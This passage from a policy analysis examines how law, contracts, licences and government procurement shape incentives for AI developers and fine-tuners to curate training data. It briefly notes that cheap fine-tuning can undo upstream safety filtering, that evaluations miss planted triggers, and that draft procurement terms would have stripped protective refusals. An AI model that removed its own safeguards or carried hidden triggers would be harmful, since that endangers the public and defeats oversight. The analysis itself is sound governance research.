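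Tsoy attributes the difference from the earlier paper to that paper's quadratic costs and simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The treatment of competition probably explains the least, because Tsoy's results hold whether the fine-tuners' products are nearly identical or almost unrelated.

The cost functions matter more. In the Laufer game, the fine-tuner makes up for missing upstream work only when a law forces it to, so the law lets the developer do less than before. In Tsoy's model, fine-tuners already make up for missing work without a law, so a weak legal minimum doesn't have this effect.

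How the developer gets paid seems to matter most. In the Laufer game, the developer receives a fixed share of revenue, which depends only on the safety of the finished product. Once the law guarantees the product's level of safety, the developer can leave the work to the fine-tuner and lose almost nothing. In Tsoy's market, the firms negotiate the fee after the developer has done its safety work, so a fine-tuner that receives a less safe model expects higher costs and pays less for it.

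Changing only this assumption supports that explanation. Suppose the firms keep the costs and revenue of the Laufer game but agree on a flat fee after the developer has finished, splitting equally what the fine-tuner would gain from using the model. Without regulation, the developer reaches a safety level of 0.25 and the product reaches 0.75. A floor below 0.75 changes nothing, and a floor of 1 makes the developer raise its own level to 0.33. Conversely, combining Tsoy's costs with a fixed revenue share can make a floor backfire again if the developer had been covering the fine-tuners' whole target. Neither paper includes these calculations.

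A rule that applied only to fine-tuners would help test whether the Laufer game or Tsoy's market is closer to the truth. Researchers could put the same questions to base models released before and after the rule, covering both the harm it regulates and similar harms it does not. The results would favor the Laufer game if base models fell behind on the regulated harm relative to the similar harms while fees stayed the same. They would favor Tsoy's market if base models kept pace and fees fell to reflect the fine-tuners' higher costs.

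Developers of open-weight models could respond differently, because they often charge no fee that could be renegotiated. A developer that filters its data to protect its reputation might decide it no longer needs to once the law makes fine-tuners deal with the problem.

### What EU law requires upstream and downstream

Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to firms that build on their models. Both must cover where the training data came from and how the developer curated it. Developers also need a copyright policy that respects owners' machine-readable opt-outs and must publish a summary of the training content using an official template.

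Apart from the copyright duty, these rules concern disclosure and set no standard for the data. They could help a fine-tuner choose between models, but a developer that filtered nothing could comply by accurately describing what it did. Developers that release models under a free and open-source licence are mostly exempt from the first two duties, although they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary. Many fine-tuners of free models therefore have no legal right to information about data curation, even though upstream filtering matters most for such models.

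The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 also requires their developers to assess and reduce serious risks. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives filtering and cleaning training data as an example, but developers can choose other measures.

The Act's most direct standard for data quality applies downstream. Article 10 requires suppliers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to use relevant and sufficiently representative data and to check it for bias. The supplier will often be a fine-tuner, and it is unclear how far this duty extends to pretraining data the fine-tuner has never seen. For bias, the EU is therefore close to the arrangement that Laufer and colleagues warn about, in which the fine-tuner must meet a minimum standard while the developer mostly has to disclose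 information.

That floor is not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the AI Act in July. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the amendment postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and the rules for those built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. This leaves time to measure how base models behave before the rules apply.

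The amendment also makes it easier for upstream developers to address bias. Suppliers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to developers of other AI systems and models.

The duties on general-purpose models remain after the amendment, and the Commission has begun to enforce them. The reference page *Digital Omnibus on AI* states that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. This is slightly too strong, since the regulation's preamble describes a weaker duty to train staff in using AI.

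### Data cleaning as one safeguard among several

The amendment bans AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material if they lack reasonable and adequate safeguards. These bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

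The preamble lists possible safeguards, including "data cleaning", refusal training, content filters and usage restrictions. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Data cleaning alone would probably not be enough for many image generators, because in the experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, a generator trained without any unsafe images still produced them.

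This minimum requirement applies to whoever supplies the finished system. A company that builds an image app on an old copy of Stable Diffusion has to add safeguards itself, while the base model's developer may not supply an app. Output filters may be enough to comply with the law in this case, which would leave nobody with a new reason to clean the original dataset.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a model provider

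A fine-tuner that changes a model enough can take on the duties of a model developer. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the threshold is reached when the changes use a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the fine-tuner can't find out that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. A fine-tuner that reaches the threshold has duties only for its own changes, including the data it added.

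Artificialy, which fine-tuned the smaller Apertus model for Ticino, would have had to train it on about 5 trillion tokens to reach this threshold, far more than any ordinary fine-tuning run uses. An executive said that only a quarter of the computing behind Cursor's Composer 2 came from its base model. If that is right, Cursor used three times as much computing as the original developer, or nine times the threshold, and would count as a provider if it offered the model in the EU.

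The threshold is a reasonable measure of how much of a model is the fine-tuner's own work, but it is a poor guide to danger. Restoring the filtered biology in *Deep Ignorance* took about 0.06% of the original compute, less than 1/500 of the threshold. A fine-tuner could therefore undo an upstream safety filter without becoming a provider.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.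 Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. The AI Office has also opened a channel through which downstream firms can report a developer, for example for missing documentation or a poor copyright policy.

This channel could give fine-tuners with no bargaining power some influence over developers. But they can complain only about problems they have noticed, and the documentation may not reveal that a dataset was badly filtered.

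Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which the EU is unlikely to achieve soon. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the new powers were about to take effect. The evaluation rules, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, provide for technical access to the model and the appointment of independent experts. Such tests have the same blind spots as a fine-tuner's own, including planted triggers and missing copyright permissions.

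Enforcement downstream is further behind. The deadline for member states to tell the Commission their single contact point for supervising AI systems was in August 2025, but only eight had done so by March 2026. The amendment also divides supervision by ownership, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. With some exceptions, the AI Office supervises a system if the same company or group developed both the system and its base model. National authorities generally supervise systems that independent fine-tuners build on somebody else's model. A fine-tuner and a developer selling similar products may therefore face different regulators, and weak national enforcement would in practice hold the fine-tuner to a lower minimum standard.

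### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at the largest developers. California's SB 53 covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the New York law with the other two, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audits Illinois added.

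| Law | Whom it mainly binds | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers above the computing and revenue thresholds | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Register, publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
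| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

None of these duties requires a developer to curate its training data. A developer can include data filtering in its safety framework, and an Illinois auditor could then check whether the developer followed it. But a developer that relies entirely on refusal training and output filters could also comply.

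The laws also leave out many of the base models that fine-tuners use. Training the larger, 70-billion-parameter Apertus model used about a sixteenth of the computing needed to fall under SB 53. Most fine-tuners are also too small to be covered. SB 53 counts fine-tuning towards its computing threshold, but its revenue threshold would still exempt small firms from its main duties. The laws therefore don't impose minimum rules on fine-tuners alone, but they also set no minimum for how clean the data should be.

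### Whether to regulate fine-tuners directly

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines whether fine-tuners should have legal duties of their own. The main reason it gives for such duties is that a fine-tuner can remove a model's safeguards or make the model more capable, sometimes without intending any harm. Rules for developers alone would not cover these changes, and no developer can predict everything that others will do with its model. If the developer's safeguards failed, a regulator with no power over fine-tuners might be unable to step in.

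Minimum safety rules face serious practical objections. Fine-tuners range from individuals to large corporations and are spread around the world, so one rule is unlikely to suit them all. Compliance costs would hurt small firms most and could discourage useful products. Many fine-tuners also know too little about the base model to find or fix the risks they create. If required to test for dangerous abilities, they would struggle to do so without knowing what the developer removed from the data or how it tested the model.

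If the rules put all the duties on developers, including preventing harmful modifications, developers may ban harmless modifications too, or stop offering fine-tuning. They also have few ways to control a model that anyone can download, apart from filtering its training data.

Williams and colleagues recommend that governments start with voluntary guidance for both developers and fine-tuners and require developers to reduce the risks from later modifications. They would add duties for fine-tuners only where these firms could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. These duties could include testing a modified model for new dangerous abilities and reporting incidents. Clearer liability rules could also help without new regulation, though Williams and colleagues think they might not be enough.

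Starting with a floor for the developer avoids the backfiring that Laufer and colleagues describe, since there would be no floor on fine-tuners for the developer to rely on. However, in their example, a floor for the developer alone yields a safety level of only 0.75, compared with 1 when both firms have floors, and the developer bears the cost. Williams and colleagues also address a different problem, as they are mainly concerned with harm to people outside the supply chain, which Laufer and colleagues' game leaves out.

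A rule for fine-tuners also has to identify the dangerous ones. According to Williams and colleagues, the AI Office expected very few fine-tuners to fall under the AI Act's rules for model providers. Lowering the computing threshold enough to cover someone who restores biology knowledge filtered out of the training data would also cover many firms that train chatbots on insurance claims or hotel bookings. A duty based on the fine-tuning data would be more precise. It could require a firm that trains a model on virology papers to test it for dangerous abilities, however little computing the firm used.

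## Licences, contracts and procurement

Few laws require a developer to clean its training data, but customers can ask for it. A fine-tuner can offer to pay for a filter or demand a written promise about the data. A government that buys AI for hundreds of offices can require such a promise before it buys. These contracts are most developed in copyright, where developers already faced lawsuits.

### Ten firms and one bill

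In the liability example, ten liable fine-tuners would each spend $2 million on a repair that one $12 million filter would make unnecessary. If each instead paid the developer $1.2 million towards the filter, each would save $800,000.

The simplest way to collect the money is a higher access fee. A developer that hosts its model could add $1.2 million to each customer's bill and offer the filtered version only to those who pay. A fee can recover savings that don't appear in anyone's sales, which matters here because the fine-tuners' only benefit is avoiding the cost of a repair.

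A royalty on the finished products is less suitable. If each product brings in $40 million a year and the developer takes 3%, the royalty also comes to $12 million in all, but the developer collects it with or without the filter. Like any revenue share, a royalty rewards the developer for cleaner data only if sales rise.

The fine-tuners could also sign a joint contract under which nobody pays unless all ten sign. If a firm refuses, the filter isn't funded and that firm has to pay for its own repair. The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed in 1998 that the organiser also pay a small bonus to everyone who signed if the plan fails. Signing is then a firm's best choice whatever the others do, because it gets either the $800,000 saving or the bonus.

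This works only if the group would really cancel. Suppose nine firms sign and the tenth holds out. The nine could split the bill at $1.33 million each and still do better than if every firm made its own repair, so the tenth expects them to go ahead without it. Each of the other nine can reason the same way, and if more than three hold out, the deal fails.

Some firms will fail to sign for more mundane reasons, such as a slow legal department. If each of ten willing firms has a 95% chance of signing in time, there is only a 60% chance that all ten will. With 100 firms, the chance is 0.6%.

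Negotiating with thousands of small customers is impractical. Split among 12,000 fine-tuners, the $12 million filter costs $1,000 each, and if every contract takes $500 of staff and lawyers' time, the paperwork adds $6 million. A posted price avoids most of this expense, but a developer that lets anyone download its model has nobody to bill. Paying customers would also struggle to tell whether the developer had run the filter, so a sensible contract would withhold payment until an auditor had checked.

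### Promises about the data

A warranty is a contractual promise that something is true. It can make up for some of what a buyer can't inspect, because a developer that lied would owe damages.

A developer could warrant that it compared every training image with a named list of known abuse material before a certain date, because it knows whether it did this and a court could examine its records. But no developer could honestly warrant that 10 trillion tokens contain no planted trigger. Lawyers often deal with such difficulties by limiting the warranty to what the seller knows. This is a bad compromise for training data, because a developer that never searched its data can truthfully say it knows of no problem.

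A fine-tuner's customers may want a warranty that covers the base model. But Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that firms in an AI supply chain tend to keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably to protect commercial secrets. A fine-tuner that vouches for the base data is therefore accepting liability for data it has never seen.

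Limits on damages weaken these promises further. Business software contracts often cap the seller's liability at about a year's fees. If ten fine-tuners each pay the developer $200,000 a year and there is a 5% chance that the warranty proves false, the developer's expected liability is at most $100,000. That might justify an inexpensive check against a blocklist, but not a $12 million filter.

### Who covers a copyright claim

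In 2023, several large providers introduced indemnities for copyright claims, promising to defend the customer in court and pay any damages. Microsoft announced one for its Copilot products in September and later extended it to OpenAI models on its cloud. Google Cloud followed in October, in a post called *Shared fate*, with separate indemnities for the data Google used for training and for what its models generate. OpenAI included an indemnity in its business terms that November, and Anthropic did the same in commercial terms that took effect in January 2024.

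| Provider's original terms | Promise about training data | What a fine-tuner had to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Yes, separate from the promise about output | The promise about output excluded deliberate infringement |
| OpenAI | Yes, as part of one promise about its services | Excluded claims to the extent that they arose from the customer's fine-tuning or data |
| Anthropic | Yes, as part of one promise about its services | Excluded claims arising from the customer's modifications or data |
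| Microsoft | No separate promise | The customer had to keep content filters and other safeguards in place |

Providers revise these terms often, so a fine-tuner has to check the version in its own contract.

The exclusions make sense when the fine-tuner added the infringing book, because the developer had no chance to check it. They are harder to apply when both firms contributed. Suppose a fine-tuned writing assistant recites pages of a novel that was in the pretraining data. The fine-tuner would blame the developer for copying the novel. The developer could reply that its own version refuses to recite books and that fine-tuning weakened the refusal. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, so both firms could be right, and the fine-tuner can't be sure in advance that the indemnity would cover such a claim.

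When a developer promises to protect customers from legal claims over its training data, the risk falls on the firm that chose the data. Each additional customer covered by the promise gives the developer another reason to clear the rights properly.

### What pirated books cost Anthropic

American copyright law has no specific exception for AI training, so courts decide whether each case is "fair use", a flexible defence that depends partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, describes two early cases with different outcomes. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the court ruled in 2025 that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies for a central library was not. Another court that year rejected the fair use defence of Ross Intelligence, which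 had used Thomson Reuters' legal material to build a competing search tool. An appeals court also ruled against Ross in September 2026.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of the piracy claims received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). It covered roughly 480,000 books, or about $3,000 each before lawyers' fees. Writing a 90,000-word book would cost $193 under Kandpal and Raffel's assumptions about typing speed and wages, so the settlement came to about sixteen times as much per book.

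Not settling would have been much riskier. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each registered work infringed, with the highest amounts reserved for wilful infringement. For 480,000 books, that comes to between $360 million and $72 billion.

Careful sourcing would have cost far less than the $1.5 billion settlement. Anthropic had downloaded more than 7 million pirated copies of books. If buying and scanning a book costs $20 (an invented but plausible figure), lawful copies of them all would have cost about $140 million, less than a tenth of the settlement. A developer that saw even a 10% chance of such a settlement would have done better to buy the books or leave them out.

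Copyright law gives developers a large gain of their own from careful data work (D in the first section). This weakens the argument that developers ignore upstream risks because the benefits go to others. However, the settlement penalised Anthropic for how it obtained the books, and the ruling left it free to train on copies it had bought. When a developer buys one copy of a book and scans it, the author receives a few dollars at most. The case therefore gives developers a strong reason to keep purchase records and avoid pirate sites, but much less reason to pay authors for training.

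The threat also depends on somebody finding out. Kochetkov notes that rights holders cannot inspect a training set and that in the EU the published summary is their only routine source of information. British collecting societies are developing a collective licence for AI training, which would spare a developer from negotiating individually with millions of authors, much as a posted price spares it from negotiating with each fine-tuner.

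### Why promises about unsafe content are rare

The four providers' original indemnities covered only intellectual property claims, so they did not apply if a fine-tuned product injured a patient or discriminated against a job applicant. OpenAI's terms also required customers to cover its losses from claims about applications they built, so for most other harms the customer indemnified OpenAI. Large customers may have privately negotiated better terms than these standard ones.

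Copyright claims are unusually well suited to indemnities because the developer can roughly estimate its worst-case liability. It knows, or could find out, which books it copied, and the law limits the damages. Few developers could estimate the cost of dangerous answers from a fine-tuned medical chatbot, because much of that cost depends on the fine-tuner's data, instructions and customers.

An indemnity for unsafe content could also make fine-tuners careless. Suppose a fine-tuner can prevent an expected $200,000 of damages by spending $50,000 on testing. It will pay for the testing if it bears the damages itself, but if its supplier covers them in full, it will save the $50,000 and leave the supplier with the expected $200,000 loss. Microsoft dealt with the same problem in its copyright indemnity by requiring customers to keep the filters on. An indemnity for unsafe content would have to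 require many more precautions, and they would differ for each product.

Customers also had less reason to press for cover against harms other than copyright infringement. In 2023, lawsuits by authors and artists threatened to put companies off buying generative AI, so promises to cover copyright claims helped to sell it. People harmed in other ways seldom sue the developer of a base model. The EU's new product liability rules may increase demand for broader cover, because a fine-tuner can owe an injured person full compensation for a defect inherited from the base model.

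A narrower promise would be workable. For example, a developer could cover claims caused by material on an agreed blocklist, provided that the fine-tuner had not added the material. The developer can check its data against the list and estimate the cost, and the fine-tuner cannot influence the outcome.

### What open-weight licences ask for

Open-weight licences give fine-tuners much less protection. The table compares four that developers use.

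| Licence | Promise about the data | Limits on use | What large users owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 (Apertus, gpt-oss and many Qwen models) | None | None in the licence itself | Nothing |
| Llama 3.3 Community License | None. The user must cover Meta's losses from claims over its use of the model. | A list of banned uses, including weapons development | Companies with over 700 million monthly users at the model's release need Meta's permission |
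| Kimi K2's modified MIT licence | None | None in the licence itself | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K2" |
| Stability AI Community License | None | A list of banned uses | Companies with over $1 million in annual revenue must buy a separate licence |

All four supply the model "as is", without a warranty. A fine-tuner that builds on a free model therefore takes on the copyright risk that a paying customer of OpenAI or Google could pass back to the provider. A fine-tuner that uses Llama may take on more, since the licence requires it to protect Meta from claims related to the fine-tuner's own use. Under Apache 2.0, a fine-tuner may sell its customers a warranty, but only in its own name, and it must cover any liability this creates for the original developers.

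Most of these terms raise no money for curation. Stability AI's licence comes closest, because it charges larger companies, which can afford to pay, and lets small ones use the model for free. This also avoids sending out thousands of tiny bills. But the licence doesn't tie the revenue to data work, and Stability AI relies on companies that run the model privately to report their use.

Kimi's naming rule might help by showing customers which upstream developer to blame. Llama's licence similarly requires products to display "Built with Llama".

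Licences that ban harmful uses restrict the fine-tuner but leave the training data unchanged. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* recommends them, but warns that they may be hard to enforce. The document grew out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, where experts from industry, universities and civil society also named the model provider as the main party responsible for filtering training data. It acknowledges that filtering takes a lot of money and expertise. Publishing a list of banned uses costs almost nothing, so a developer short of money is more likely to do that than to filter its data.

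### How licence terms get lost

Fine-tuners often drop the licence terms they inherit. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, which traced the descendants of models on Hugging Face, found that licences tend to change from restrictive commercial terms to more permissive ones, often in breach of the original licence. Documentation also gets shorter with each generation of models, so someone choosing a third-generation model may learn less about the original data than someone who downloads the base model.

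Licence terms are also lost when programmers build models into software. Jewitt and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, audited the licences of 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the cases where an application used a model, programmers dropped restrictive terms by releasing the application under a permissive licence.

These studies compare the licences that people declare, so they can't show how many users break a ban on weapons work or hide a product that has passed a revenue threshold. But a firm that doesn't copy a licence file correctly is unlikely to pay upstream developers because the licence requires it. Suing is rarely worthwhile, because most derivative models have hardly any users and earn nothing.

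### One buyer for many users

A large buyer can avoid several of these problems. Suppose a government buys from all ten fine-tuners and accepts only products built on filtered data. Any fine-tuner that refuses to contribute then loses the sale, and each one that contributes can recover its $1.2 million through a higher price. Private customers of the same products benefit from the filter without paying for it.

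A buyer can get fine-tuners to pay for a filter only if its business is worth more to them than the filter costs. If government sales earn each of the ten firms only $500,000 in profit, together they have $5 million at stake and would give up the customer rather than pay for a $12 million filter. Some filters cost only a few hundred thousand dollars to run, and a much smaller buyer would be enough to get one of those funded.

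Companies can also act together. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large businesses, proposed standards in 2023 for recording where a dataset came from and what its users may do with it. Standards like these give buyers a common set of questions and save suppliers from filling in a different form for every customer. But they don't set a level of safety that the data must meet.

### What American agencies must ask

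*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, April 2025) is one of two main memoranda on buying AI from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. Its main rule on training data requires contracts to stop suppliers from using non-public agency data to train commercial models without the agency's consent. The rule applies to future training and does not require suppliers to clean the data already used to train the model on sale. The memorandum also gave agencies deadlines for updating their processes and contract terms, according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025).

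The second memorandum, M-26-04, carries out an executive order against "woke AI". OMB's director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to require that language models be truthful and ideologically neutral. When they buy one, agencies must request four things:

- the developer's policy on acceptable uses
- "model, system, and/or data cards", which are summaries of how the developer built and tested the model
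- guides for users
- a way for users to report biased answers

Because of the "and/or", a supplier can comply with a system card that barely mentions the data, such as the GPT-6 Astra card, which has a single sentence on filtering. The memorandum acknowledges that few suppliers produce all three kinds of card.

An agency that plans a sensitive use may ask for more, including details of pretraining that affect the accuracy of the answers, results of bias tests, and information about any training done abroad. A supplier that isn't the original developer may have to disclose its own fine-tuning and filters. An agency can also ask about changes made to comply with foreign regulations, which could reveal a policy of respecting copyright opt-outs under EU law.

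These requirements do not bind the base-model developer if the agency buys from someone else. Vought concedes that when an agency buys through a reseller, what it can learn depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate. Free open-source models are exempt, although agencies should still examine them before use. But if a fine-tuner sells a product based on a free model, the agency can demand documents that the fine-tuner may have no right to obtain.

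The memorandum does give agencies one way to reward better data. They may use the disclosures to compare bids, provided they announce this in advance. An agency could therefore award points for a documented filter, allowing a careful developer to win against a cheaper rival. But agencies don't have to do this, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it, so developers have little assurance that data work for a future model will be rewarded.

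### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs purchasing contracts that many agencies share. In 2026 it wrote a standard clause for AI products, and it dropped duties on base-model developers as it revised the text. The first version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March. The second appeared in June, and the lawyers Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) analysed it in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. Will (2026) reported on the final text in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

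| Version | Whom the duties reach | Main duty concerning training |
|---|---|---|
| March draft | The contractor, which answers for any firm that provides, runs or licenses the AI system | Make commercial efforts to ensure that the system is truthful and neutral |
| June draft | Also developers, operators, integrators and service providers, through four separate sets of terms | Do not embed partisan judgements, including by the choice of training data |
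| Final clause | The contractor and subcontractors that handle government data | Make reasonable efforts to design, train and configure the model to answer factual questions accurately |

The June draft would have reached furthest upstream by setting terms for model developers. Contractors objected. The Professional Services Council, a trade association, called the duties on open-weight developers unworkable (PSC, 2026), and Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The final clause largely adopts that principle.

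This rule is sensible for the clause's main purpose, which is keeping government information secret. If a reseller passes an agency's questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer handles government data and the clause applies to it. If a fine-tuner instead downloads the model and runs it on its own machines, the base-model developer receives no government data and has no duties under the clause. The rule works badly for curation because it doesn't cover the firm that chose the training data.

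The contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause and must use its best efforts to vet its subcontractors. It must also report a material violation within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, a condition that an ordinary fine-tuner could not get a large developer to accept.

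The final clause may give a small advantage to developers that open their data. Contractors don't have to pass the clause's rules on foreign control down to developers of "fully open" models, whose training datasets, code and parameters are all available for public inspection, but they do have to pass them down to developers that publish only a model's parameters. The exemption rewards publication regardless of how clean the data is.

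The government may also run its own tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and suspend a model at any time. Under both drafts it could keep its test questions secret, so a developer could not train its model on the answers. These tests miss the same problems as a fine-tuner's own tests.

The financial penalty is modest. If the government ends an order because the contractor broke the terms, the contractor is liable for the cost of removing the system only up to 25% of the order's value, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. Losing future government business would usually cost the contractor more.

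### European model clauses

Public buyers in the EU can use the *EU Model Contractual AI Clauses* (2025), optional terms published through the European Commission's network for public buyers. One version covers high-risk systems, and a lighter one covers other AI.

The high-risk version comes closer to a standard for training data than the American terms do. It follows Article 10 of the AI Act, so the supplier promises that the datasets used to develop the system have gone through suitable checks, including checks for bias. It also covers rights to the datasets. A public body can hold its supplier to these standards by contract even though the EU has postponed the legal duty until December 2027.

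The promise binds the supplier, which is often a fine-tuner. Whether the base-model developer owes anything depends on its contract with the supplier. Article 25 of the AI Act will help, because it requires the supplier of a high-risk system and the firms that provide its components to agree in writing on the information and technical help the supplier needs. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. But a developer that lets anyone download its model may have no contact with the fine-tuner, and it is unclear how the two would sign an agreement.

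### Whether purchasing rules change the data

So far, the American rules have changed paperwork more visibly than developers' data practices. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their policies. The Department of Energy (2026) made its own version mandatory for contracting officers in May. The GSA clause took effect only on 19 October, and Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, found that some commenters on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice. No published study has compared developers' data practices before and after these rules. A later edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index could at least show whether companies that sell to the government start to disclose more.

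The better evidence is indirect. Ticino cited concerns about training data as an important reason for changing base models, and the companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses disclosed more than the rest. These cases suggest that a customer who cares about data can influence a supplier, or at least find another. They don't show that a standard form has the same effect when the official filling it in has no particular interest in the answer.

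Hickok (2026) criticises M-26-04 for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for scrutinising existing contracts too weakly. Box-ticking is a serious worry, because an agency meets the minimum rule by receiving a system card, even if nobody reads it. It would be more useful for agencies to ask suppliers which topics they filtered and what share of documents they removed, which a supplier could answer on one page.

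Small suppliers complain instead about the fixed cost of compliance. Reviewing a long clause, collecting written assurances from subcontractors and watching for changes in a model cost nearly the same for a small order as for a large one. If this work costs $50,000, it takes up half the value of a $100,000 order but 0.5% of a $10 million one. PSC warned that the June draft could burden small businesses disproportionately. GSA later narrowed the clause to exclude AI that a contractor uses only internally. A shared register could reduce the cost further, because the base-model developer would document its data once and every fine-tuner could refer to the same entry.

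A buyer's aims may also conflict with public safety. The June draft banned embedding partisan judgements through training data, which could have discouraged useful filtering. A developer that removes hateful text has to decide what counts as hateful, and an official could see that decision as ideological. The final clause mostly dropped this language, so the risk is smaller, but the draft shows that a powerful customer can push developers towards either more or less filtering.

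The March and June drafts also barred models from refusing a government request because of the supplier's own policies, although they did not require anyone to retrain a model. Such a term can remove refusals that protect the public. It has much less effect on knowledge left out of the training data, because a model that never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous cannot explain it even if it complies with the request. Data filtering may therefore withstand a customer's demands better than safeguards that a supplier can turn off, but this customer would not have paid for that benefit.
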